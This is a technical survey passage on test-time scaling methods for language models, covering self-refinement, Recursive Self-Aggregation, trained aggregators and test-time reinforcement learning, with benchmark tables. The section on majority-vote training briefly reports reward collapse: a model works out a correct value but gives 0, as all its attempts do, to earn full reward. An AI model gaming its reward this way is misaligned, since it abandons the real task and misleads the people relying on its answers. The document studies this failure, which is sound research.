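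Grading a proof five times, like repeated judging in general, catches errors that the grader misses at random but not errors it misses consistently. A grader that randomly misses a fatal error 30% of the time would miss it five times in a row only 0.24% of the time. Requiring a proof to pass all five gradings also rejects some good proofs, because a proof with a 90% chance of passing each grading has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

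It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so part of the next step's effect was to give it more tokens to finish. Huang and Yang also ran the procedure several times without holding the total computation constant. The comparison with 32 attempts is therefore good evidence for the complete pipeline but weaker evidence for revision itself.

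### Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning

A weaker model may not grade its own proofs and solutions reliably enough to decide when to stop revising them. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs many separate chains, each of which checks and rewrites its solution for a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the model judges it correct. It then takes a majority vote over the chains' answers.

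For each problem, a chain that runs long enough is correct with probability $r/(r+d)$, the same limit as before. If repairs are more likely than losses, most chains end up correct, even if both are rare. The vote can succeed even when losses are more likely. With $r=0.01$ and $d=0.02$, one third of the chains end up correct, which is enough to win if no single wrong answer is as common. At these rates, a chain's probability of being correct takes about 80 rounds to move 91% of the way to its limit.

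The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, a vote among 128 ordinary answers failed on nine. Voting over revision chains solved five of these nine, including one that the model had never solved in 128 attempts. With the same model, the Olympiad pipeline solved only two of the nine, because it stopped too early on some problems and accepted wrong answers on others. Over the full contests, a single chain's average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% for 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% for 2025.

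Revision changed which answer was most common, and extra votes alone cannot do that. This is encouraging for a method without external reward, but the result comes from nine problems and one model.

Liu and colleagues estimate that 80 rounds on one problem take about 10 million tokens. A single chain could use that many, since each round makes two calls of up to 64,000 tokens each, so 64 chains could need several hundred million. For most of the problems the method eventually solved, the vote improved quickly within the first ten rounds, so a much shorter run would have achieved much of the improvement.

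### Trained verifiers and feedback from tools

A separate verifier trained on graded solutions provides an external reward, unlike a model prompted to grade itself. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes DeepSeekMath-V2, which has a trained generator, a trained verifier and a meta-verifier that checks the verifier's criticisms. DeepSeekMath-V2's results are therefore not evidence that an ordinary model can correct itself when prompted.

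Training a model only to revise its answers is not enough either. The revision model that Snell and colleagues trained often changed correct answers to incorrect ones, probably because it was trained only on revisions of incorrect answers.

Programs can also provide feedback without access to the correct answer. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports. A program checked whether the cited figures existed, the arithmetic was right and the units matched. If it rejected an answer, the model could use the program's findings to repair it.

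| Token budget per question | Single call | Planning, checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At the smallest budget, planning used up the tokens needed for an answer. The system's first lead, at 1,500 tokens, cannot come from repair, because the system allowed repairs only from 3,000 tokens. Even with budgets of 8,000 or more, it attempted a repair on only 12% to 19% of questions. Better planning and selection among several candidates probably contributed much of the gain. The single-call system could not use spare tokens for extra answers, so the experiment doesn't show that checking an answer works better than voting among several.

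Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) reported almost no gain on mathematics without outside feedback, but a gain of over five points when an external source told the model that its answer was wrong. Even a reliable right-or-wrong signal removes the main risk of revision, because the model no longer changes answers that are already correct.

### Revision chains that get stuck

A chain can also fail by returning to the same ideas. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, call a group of similar answers an attractor if the process rarely leaves it. They studied three methods, including self-refinement, with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and games. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four states. For self-refinement alone, about 45% did.

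Settling on an answer is harmless if the answer is right. But in 15.4% of the pairs where both runs got stuck on the same problem, one run had reached a correct answer and the other had only wrong ones. Once a run is stuck at a wrong attractor, the repair rate in the earlier formula has fallen almost to zero, so further rounds are wasted.

Rance and colleagues randomly chose among GPT-OSS-120B and two weaker models for each call. For self-refinement, this cut the share of runs that got stuck early from about 41% to 21%. Across the three methods, the share of problems for which the mixture found a correct answer was 3.3 percentage points higher than with the same number of independent attempts. With GPT-OSS-120B alone, revision had not consistently beaten independent attempts.

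A method can find a correct answer at some point and still return a wrong one. In a test with a method that revises several solutions together, the mixture was also more likely to abandon correct answers, and the strong model alone had the highest final accuracy. Gradually adjusting the mixture instead produced a gain of about two points on two benchmarks.

### Deciding whether to revise, vote or start afresh

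A system could revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide when to revise, using signals from the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier blocked the useful revisions, so accuracy stayed at 56.1%. These results are exploratory, and the thresholds for some classifiers may have been tuned on the same data used to evaluate them.

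Disagreement between answers is a simpler signal. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that voting worked better when at least five of six answers agreed, and that rewriting the question worked better otherwise. To rewrite, the model restates the problem in simpler terms and solves the new version from scratch, without its old mistakes in the prompt.

The PIVOT method first draws two answers and returns the shared answer if they agree. If they differ, it draws two more and applies the same test. If the second pair also disagrees, the model rewrites the question and solves the new version once. PIVOT therefore uses two model calls on easy problems and six on the hardest.

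| Model, average of seven mathematics benchmarks | Single answer | Vote among six | PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 68.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.4% | 66.2% | 69.4% |

PIVOT used about half as many tokens as the vote among six. The gains are surprisingly large for a single fresh attempt, and part of them may come from the limit of 8,000 tokens per call, which can cut off long solutions to contest problems, but Lin and colleagues report that PIVOT kept its lead when the limit was 16,000. Like voting, PIVOT can still return a wrong answer if the model repeats the same mistake, and in that case it may never rewrite the question.

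## Can a model keep improving by combining its own answers?

In aggregation, a model reads several candidate solutions to a problem and tries to write a better one. The method needs no external reward. Unlike majority voting, it also works for programs and prose, and it can return an answer that none of the candidates gave. Repeating the step usually raises accuracy for several rounds, but the solutions grow more alike, and both mistakes and good ideas can spread through them.

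### How old solutions can yield a new answer

Venkatraman and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for the sum of all divisors of 9! that end in 1. The number 9! is $2^7\times3^4\times5\times7$. A divisor ending in 1 can't be a multiple of 2 or 5, so it must be a product of 3s and 7s. Only 1, 21 and 81 qualify, and they add up to 103. The prompt included four earlier solutions, only one of which ignored even divisors, and that one initially left out the factor 7. The new solution used the same shortcut, included the 7, and listed the ten remaining products in a table, which none of the four had done.

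When a model answers correctly after reading several candidate solutions, it may have copied a correct one, joined steps from several flawed ones, or solved the problem afresh. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) built a test that required the model to combine candidates. Each answer was the sum of two values, and each value came from a different wrong candidate. A Qwen model solved 76.7% of these problems when it could read the candidates' solutions, but none when it had only the problem or only the candidates' final answers. The model can therefore combine information, although adding two given values is much easier than merging two unfinished proofs.

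Early work trained models to combine answers. In *From Drafts to Answers*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model merge several drafts for each of 64,000 requests, then trained smaller models on the results. The best of these, with 8 billion parameters, merged its own drafts over several rounds and beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a test with general chatbot requests. Part of the gain may come from imitating the larger model's writing.

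### One round of Recursive Self-Aggregation

Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), which Venkatraman and his co-authors introduced, works with an untrained prompt:

1. The model writes N solutions independently. They form the first population.
2. For each of N new solutions, a program picks K members of the population at random.
3. The model reads the problem and these K solutions and writes an improved one. The prompt warns that the candidates may be wrong and asks for a different strategy if all of them are.
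4. The N new solutions replace the old ones. After T rounds, the program returns one solution at random.

A vote could also select the final answer, but the experiments selected one at random to measure the population itself. With K = 1, the method reduces to self-refinement. Evolutionary search also builds new candidates from old ones, but it needs scores to choose the parents.

Here is one round for the divisor problem with N = 4 and K = 2, using invented solutions. Solutions A and D omit the factor 7, find 1 and 81, and answer 82. Solution B stops too early, finds 1 and 21, and answers 22. Solution C omits 1, finds 21 and 81, and answers 102.

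| Random pair | What the model does | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Takes 81 from A and 21 from B | 103 |
| A and D | Repeats the omission that both share | 82 |
| B and C | Takes 1 from B and 81 from C | 103 |
| C and D | Follows C and leaves out 1 | 102 |

A vote among the first four solutions would have returned 82. After one round, half of the solutions are correct, so a random pair in the next round has a 5/6 chance of including at least one correct solution.

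### Comparison with voting and self-refinement

The main experiments used the same Qwen model with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. AIME-25 and HMMT-25 are math contests, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The games and pattern puzzles come from a collection called Reasoning Gym.

| Method | AIME-25 | HMMT-25 | LiveCodeBench | Games | Pattern puzzles | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
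| Single answer | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 53.9% | 42.3% | 41.9% |
| Selection by the model's own verdicts | 48.2% | 32.8% | 50.9% | 56.4% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Self-refinement | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 65.5% | 49.2% | 43.5% |
| Majority voting | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 65.2% | 46.1% | 48.2% |
| One aggregation of four solutions | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 65.2% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| RSA | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 52.0% | 47.4% |

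RSA scored highest on every benchmark except SuperGPQA, where voting benefits from answers that are easy to group. Voting led there by only 0.8 points in a single run of 1,000 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. RSA's lead over voting is less certain on AIME-25 than on HMMT-25, since each contest has only 30 problems and the AIME-25 score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs.

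Voting drew 160 answers per problem to match RSA's number of calls, but self-refinement made only ten revisions. A separate test gives better evidence that several solutions are more useful than one. With N fixed at 16, raising K from 1 to 2 produced the largest gain.

Comparing methods at the same number of answers does not equalize their cost, because every RSA call after the first round must also read four solutions, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Farmanfarmaian measured the difference for single aggregations in which all four candidates were wrong. On average, the model read 18,722 tokens and wrote 1,737 for an aggregation, while it read 218 and wrote 8,310 for a fresh attempt. If input and output tokens cost the same, the aggregation is 2.4 times as expensive. If output tokens cost 3.3 times as much as input tokens, it is about 12% cheaper. The aggregation was faster, with a median of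 14 seconds against 56, because a model processes its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. Farmanfarmaian cut each candidate off at its first answer, so RSA, which passes on whole solutions, would have more to read.

RSA also helped a much stronger model. On the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%, beating Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost. Google's interface returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the summaries evidently gave RSA enough information to improve the answers. The team compared this result with repeated refinement of one solution, so it's unclear how much a vote would have raised the score.

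### Does accuracy rise with every round?

Venkatraman and colleagues describe the improvement over rounds as monotonic, meaning that accuracy never falls. This was true of nearly all their tasks over ten rounds, but accuracy on the pattern puzzles declined after the fifth round.

Increasing K, the number of solutions in each prompt, spreads good ideas faster, but gains were small beyond K = 3, perhaps because the model makes poor use of very long prompts. Increasing N, the population size, adds variety. Accuracy rose as N grew from 4 towards 32, then fell slightly on AIME-25 and the games at the largest sizes. Good solutions take longer to spread through a large population, so a higher N needs more rounds or a higher K. A smaller population is better if there is time for only a few rounds and the prompt has no room for more solutions.

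The team also measured how much the solutions on AIME-25 differed from one another, using numerical representations of their text. This diversity jumped after the first aggregation and then fell steadily, faster with a larger K. Over the rounds, the population's coverage stayed about level on the two mathematics contests and dropped by 6% to 8% on LiveCodeBench, while Pass@1 climbed towards coverage.

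This suggests that RSA improved accuracy mainly by spreading correct answers that were already in the first population. If combining flawed solutions had often solved new problems, coverage would have risen, unless just as many problems had lost their last correct solution. For a given N, accuracy therefore levels off near the population's coverage as rounds are added.

### When a correct minority survives

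Aggregation can succeed even when voting would select a wrong answer, because the model processes the reasoning in the solutions. Farmanfarmaian grouped sets of four solutions to AIME-25 and HMMT-25 problems by how many were correct, then compared a single aggregation with a fresh attempt by the same model.

| Correct solutions among the four | Aggregation | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
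| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Aggregation usually produced the correct answer when only one of the four solutions was correct, while a vote could return that answer only through a tie. When all four were wrong, reading them hurt more than it helped. When two or more were correct, voting scored higher than aggregation and needed no further model call. The experiment covers only 60 problems, and the differences between aggregation and a fresh attempt in the second row and between aggregation and voting in the third could be due to chance.

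Part of the harm seems to come from copying. When none of the four candidate solutions was correct, 85% of aggregation's wrong answers on AIME-25 matched one of the candidates, compared with 37% for fresh attempts, which could match only by coincidence. Replacing the displayed answer with another wrong value made the model about seven percentage points more likely to give that value. However, showing solutions to unrelated problems also reduced accuracy, by 16 points, so a long and distracting prompt may itself be harmful. On AIME-25, accuracy fell from 25% with two wrong solutions to 4% with eight.

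The rates in the table give a rough idea of how a minority can grow over several rounds. If a share $x$ of a large population is correct and K = 4, the expected share after the next round is

$$x'=0.155\,q_0+0.672\,q_1+0.887\,(1-q_0-q_1),$$

where $q_0=(1-x)^4$ is the chance that a random set of four has no correct solution and $q_1=4x(1-x)^3$ is the chance that it has exactly one. Starting from 25%, the share rises to 56%, 82% and 88% in three rounds. Averages hide large differences between problems, however. A correct solution is harder to recognise when the other three agree on the same plausible mistake.

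If a solution appears only once in the population, each set of $K$ solutions includes it with probability $K/N$, so about $K$ of the $N$ sets contain it. If the model reproduces its answer from such a set with probability $a$, the next population has about $Ka$ copies. The answer spreads if $Ka$ exceeds 1 and tends to die out otherwise. With $K = 4$, $a$ must exceed 25% for the answer to spread. A lone correct solution can also disappear because no set happens to include it. With $N = 16$, this happens 12% of the time for $K = 2$ but only 1% for $K = 4$.

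### When a shared error spreads

The same rule applies to mistakes. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, ran RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems. Raising N from 8 to 128 took about 16 times as much computation and lowered final accuracy by six points.

One problem shows how this can happen. The task required a complete program, but in 5.8% of the first responses the model tried to call an outside tool instead, which always failed. The model copied this mistake in later solutions, and by the last round 40% of the population contained it. With N = 8, the mistake remained rare. A population of eight has a 62% chance of starting with no such response, whereas a population of 128 will almost certainly start with several. This single problem illustrates one cause of the six-point decline but doesn't show how much of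 the decline it explains.

A population can also settle on one group of similar answers too early. Across three models and three benchmarks, Rance and colleagues found that between 61% and 89% of RSA runs settled this way within the first four rounds, a higher share on average than for self-refinement. But settling early was less risky with RSA. When two RSA runs on the same problem had both settled, about 10% of the pairs had one run with a correct answer and one with only wrong answers, compared with 17% for self-refinement.

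### Removing weak solutions or selecting one

Buvanesh and his co-authors stopped the error from spreading by having the model grade the population. Their method, SCORPIO, splits the solutions into random groups of four and has the model score each group together. It repeats this with new groups and averages each solution's scores. The next round can use only the higher-scoring half. On the problem with the tool calls, the mistake nearly vanished and accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. With SCORPIO, larger populations improved accuracy across the benchmark instead of reducing it. The grading requires extra model calls but no external reward.

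As with the judges described earlier, repeated grading averages out random errors but not consistent ones. Let $p$ be the chance that the model scores a particular wrong solution at least as high as a particular correct one. This chance splits into two parts:

$$p=p^2+p(1-p).$$

The first part is a squared bias, and the second measures inconsistency between repeated gradings. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough grading, bias makes up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. When they used SCORPIO to select one of 128 solutions, accuracy levelled off an average of 14 points below coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro also levelled off on command-line tasks, about nine points below the coverage of its eight attempts.

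If aggregation mostly makes more copies of answers already among the samples, selecting one of those answers directly might achieve much of the gain with fewer model calls. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* describes a selection rule that requires no further generation. The rule favours solutions with low confidence early on and high confidence at the end. With 64 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, the best version of the rule raised accuracy on HMMT from 76.5% to 80.7%, while picking the solution with the highest average confidence lowered it to 68.0%. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy with this model kept rising up to 128 samples, but on HMMT it sometimes fell.

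The rule also works inside an agent, where it chose among 32 proposed edits each time the agent made a large change to a program. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified faults that GPT-OSS-120B repaired from 23.0% to 26.9%. With a stronger coding model, the share rose from 65.3% to 67.3%, and the run took 18 hours instead of 8. These gains are smaller than RSA's, although the models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison. A selection rule also cannot solve a problem when every candidate is wrong.

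### Training a model to aggregate

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at aggregation. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 28,000 mathematics problems and puzzles, rewarding correct answers. With RSA, the trained model did worse than the original on four of five benchmarks. The training prompts contained only the problem, whereas RSA prompts from the second round onwards also contain four solutions. Such training also often makes a model's answers less varied, which may have contributed by leaving less to combine.

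To fix this, they added four of the original model's solutions to half of the training prompts. For a problem $x$ with known answer $y$ and a set of solutions $S$, these prompts train the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,S)}\left[r(\tau,y)\right],$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the model in training, and $r$ the reward for the new solution $\tau$. The other half of the prompts kept the bare problem, so the model also practised writing first solutions. With RSA, this version beat the ordinarily trained one on all five benchmarks and clearly beat the original on four, with AIME-25 as the exception. It improved on LiveCodeBench even though the training set had no programming problems, so the skill seems to carry over to new kinds of task.

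Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to combine solutions in a single round. The table shows its results when it combines eight solutions from a model of the same size without this training.

| Method | AIME-25 | HMMT-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| Majority voting | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Best-of-8 with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 40.4% | 22.0% |
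| Aggregation without training | 44.9% | 27.9% |
| Trained aggregator | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| Coverage of the eight solutions | 61.4% | 44.3% |

Untrained aggregation was about as good as voting here, so most of the advantage came from training. The trained aggregator's gain over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and the two did about equally well when many solutions agreed.

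The mix of training examples also affected accuracy. Hard sets, in which the most common answer is wrong, teach the model to recover a correct minority answer. Training on hard sets alone gave 46.1% on AIME-25, adding every easy set gave 46.7%, and adding half as many easy sets as hard ones gave 50.0%. The model rarely earns a reward if it sees only hard sets, but it can succeed by following the majority if most sets are easy. Zhao and colleagues also trained one model both to write the solutions and to combine them, with similar results, so the method does not need a separate aggregator.

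### Stopping once the answer is settled

RSA follows a fixed schedule, so every problem gets the same computation whether or not it needs it, as *ODSA* (2026) points out. *BARSA* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues) describes an entry to the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize that varies the number of rounds. All problems in the competition share one time limit. After each round, the system checks how the answers are distributed and how much time is left, then either accepts the current answer or aggregates again.

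Its submissions averaged 40.4 points on the public leaderboard. Standard RSA averaged 37.9 and a vote among eight answers averaged 36.7, both with a scheduler that also adapted to the time available. Scores varied by one or two points between submissions and the comparison was not controlled, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The team found that further rounds helped most when the right answer was in the minority or the distribution of answers was still shifting. Aggregation often failed when most solutions agreed on a deceptive wrong answer. A rule that stops when solutions broadly agree would not catch these cases either.

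### Results beyond mathematics and code

Aggregation helps most when different attempts get different parts of a problem right. *To aggregate or Not to Aggregate?* (2026) measured how much of the gap between a single answer and the coverage of eight attempts could be closed by aggregation. Aggregation closed 48% of the gap for structured reasoning such as proofs and 57% for questions that the model researched with tools. For medical questions without tools, it closed only 21%, although the gap was about as wide. Medical attempts tended to offer competing interpretations of a case, and a model can't merge incompatible diagnoses the way it can merge two halves of a proof. Searching with tools improved the single medical answers but did not make aggregation much more useful.

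Repeated rounds of aggregation helped mainly with open-ended proofs. For research with tools, a single round achieved most of the gain with less compute. Once the model has gathered the evidence from all the attempts, further rounds add little.

Agents that operate websites have benefited less. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) used RSA to choose an agent's actions on the WebArena-Lite benchmark. Increasing the model calls from 24 to 80 raised the success rate only from 41.0% to 43.6%. Applying RSA to the agent's overall plans did worse than every baseline, possibly because an error in a plan affects every action that follows from it.

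### Combining long agent runs

A research agent may take a hundred steps and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, so eight complete runs don't fit in one prompt. Combining only the final answers discards the evidence behind them, and summarising every run takes a lot of compute and loses detail. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AggAgent, an aggregator that can look up details in the runs. It first reads the eight final answers. Before writing its own answer, it can search any run for keywords or open a range of steps, for example to check whether a web page supported a claim.

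They tested three models on four sets of search questions and two sets of tasks that require long reports. The scores are averages over all six sets.

| Model | Single run | Combining final answers | Combining summaries | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.0 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.2 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 57.3 |

AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, while summarising them added 41%. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical questions, AggAgent raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 8.7 to 28.0. The medical results above were weak, but HealthBench-Hard grades long answers against a list of criteria, so an answer can gain points by including what several runs found.

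The team also tried a version that picks the best run and returns its answer unchanged. It came close to AggAgent on search questions, where a run is usually either right or wrong. It fell well behind on long reports, where the good parts are spread across several runs.

When MiniMax-M2.5 combined eight runs from the weaker GLM-4.7-Flash, its accuracy on one search benchmark exceeded the runs' coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one run answered correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 must therefore have correctly answered some questions that every run got wrong. This shows that combining scattered evidence can yield a new correct answer, but because MiniMax-M2.5 is the stronger model, it doesn't show that GLM-4.7-Flash could have found that answer by combining its own runs.

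## Can a model train on a single problem without a reward for that problem?

Test-time training changes the model's weights for one problem, or a small set of problems, before the model gives its final answer, whereas voting, self-refinement and aggregation leave the weights unchanged. TTT-Discover uses an external score for this training. The methods in this section have no score for the target problem, so the model trains on its own votes or on practice problems it writes.

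Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely. Each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, so the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same reward.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's majority answer to a problem as correct. The model writes 64 answers to each problem and trains on 32 of them, with a reward of 1 for matching the most common of the 64 and 0 otherwise. The updated model generates new answers in the next round, so the majority answers can improve along with the model.

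The team trained on a whole benchmark at a time, without its answer key. The table shows pass@1 before and after.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 35.6% to 68.1% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% to 10.0% | 23.3% to 32.3% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9% to 46.7% | 57.8% to 69.1% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |

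Some of the starting models did badly for reasons other than the difficulty of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct, so the model had probably learned mainly to finish and state its answer. This explanation is less likely for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 51.7% to 69.2%.

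### How training can beat the first vote

When the majority answer is right, rewarding it makes the model give it more often, which raises pass@1. This effect alone could raise pass@1 only to the accuracy of the initial vote. But on AMC, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote over 16 answers, so training must also have corrected the model's answers to some problems on which the vote was wrong.

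Zuo and his co-authors point out that rewards can be accurate even when labels are not. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. If ten answers include the right one once, one wrong answer twice and seven other wrong answers once each, the repeated wrong answer wins the vote. Seven of the ten rewards are still correct, because the seven other wrong answers earn 0. But the three incorrect rewards give the repeated wrong answer a weight of +0.8 and the right answer a weight of −0.2. High reward accuracy therefore doesn't explain how training could lead the model to the right answer on this problem.

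A better explanation is that the model learns from other problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the updates that majority labels and correct labels produce from the same answers. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own answers accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effects of wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the effects of correct labels shared a direction. For 76 problems where the majority was wrong, the combined update still favoured the right answer in 82% of cases.

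The kind of error in the rewards mattered more than the number of errors. Reversing about 30% of the correct rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but reversing a similar share based on answer length turned the update away from the correct direction.

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems where the majority answer had been wrong, it became correct on 13, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Training on correct labels still worked better. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority labels, and to 84.5% after training on correct ones.

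When a model trains on a single problem, no other problems can outweigh a wrong label. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using the model's confidence as the reward instead of its votes. Training corrected the model's answer on two problems and made a correct answer wrong on one. On the other 22, it only made the model more certain.

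### When a wrong majority reinforces itself

He and colleagues also derived how the majority answer's share $p$ grows on a single problem. If $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for changing the model, each round moves the share towards

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

which multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the most common wrong answer has a share of 40% and the right answer 30%, and that each round doubles the odds. The wrong answer rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds, while the right one falls to 21%, 14% and 8%. Actual updates take smaller steps, but if the majority answer stays the same, its share still approaches 100%.

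Sampling more answers for the vote makes the label more stable but can't correct it when the most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, note that such an error is generally impossible to detect without outside information. Their method addresses only the random variation in votes, by making more cautious updates when the votes are split. It matched or beat the strongest TTRL baseline in 24 of 30 tests.

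When training covers many problems, the model can also earn full reward by giving the same answer to all of them. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Its other attempts all ended in 0 too, so every attempt earned full reward.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. When they trained on about 17,000 contest problems with majority labels, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. He et al. delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps by tuning the settings, but could not prevent it. In a separate 600-step test, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. On a small set, the attempts at each problem soon agree,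 so their rewards are equal and the updates nearly stop.

TTRL is therefore safer on a small test set, but it also stops improving early. A user with enough compute for the training also has enough for a large vote, so the fairest comparison is between votes before and after training. Shafayat and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found limited gains, which were larger on larger test sets. Wilson's team cites a much larger gain for the same model in the original TTRL experiments, where its score on MATH-500 with 64 votes rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

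### Practice problems instead of votes

Test-Time Self-Play is designed for one target problem and uses neither votes nor scores on that problem during training. Yoshiyama and colleagues add two adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to a frozen Qwen3-8B. One adapter makes the model a proposer that writes practice problems, and the other makes it a solver. Each step works as follows:

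1. The proposer reads the target problem and, after the first step, a few earlier practice problems with the solver's success rates. It drafts a new problem and a reference program that solves it.
2. The model rewrites the problem statement to match what the reference program does, and writes test inputs. Running the program on these inputs supplies the expected outputs.
3. A filter removes problems whose programs crash, run too long or always give the same output. The proposer receives a penalty for them.
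4. The solver makes eight attempts at each of 48 practice problems, of which 16 are new and 32 come from earlier steps. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both adapters.

One target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest greatest common divisor of any group of $K$ numbers from the list that includes it. With the list 4, 6, 9, 12 and $K=2$, the result for 9 is 3, since 3 also divides 6 and 12. The first practice problem is to find the largest integer that divides at least $K$ of the numbers. The next is to count how many numbers each divisor divides. The last is to find each number's largest divisor that divides at least $K$ numbers in the list, which is the key to solving the target problem.

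If the solver succeeds on a share $r$ of its attempts at a practice problem, the proposer earns

$$1-2\left|r-\tfrac12\right|.$$

Four successes in eight attempts earn 1, two or six earn 0.5, and none or eight earn 0. The solver learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because all its attempts get the same reward. For the same reason, it returns to an earlier problem only if its latest success rate on that problem was between 10% and 80%.

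### Results on hard programming problems

The team tested the method on 28 problems from LiveCodeBench that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Each method submitted eight programs per problem. A verifier filtered the programs, and the score was the share of accepted programs that were correct. The team used the artificial verifiers described earlier, as well as the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, and both sets of tests together.

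Test-Time Self-Play scored highest whichever verifier filtered the programs, and its score varied little between verifiers. With no verifier, it raised mean accuracy by 35 percentage points. The original model's average success rate on these problems was about 27%.

Training made almost no difference on the nine problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time, so the gain on the other 19 must have averaged about 50 points. With the strongest verifiers, training did slightly worse than plain sampling on those nine problems, because sampling could still produce a rare correct program for the verifier to find. The proposer apparently can't write a useful series of practice problems when the model almost never solves the target.

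Voting on the programs' outputs did slightly better than self-play on the ten of 28 problems where the correct behaviour was already the most common. When the correct behaviour was second most common, voting did much worse than self-play. When it was third or lower, voting failed, while self-play still solved some problems. Training on practice problems can therefore help a model solve the target problem even when its most common answer is initially wrong.

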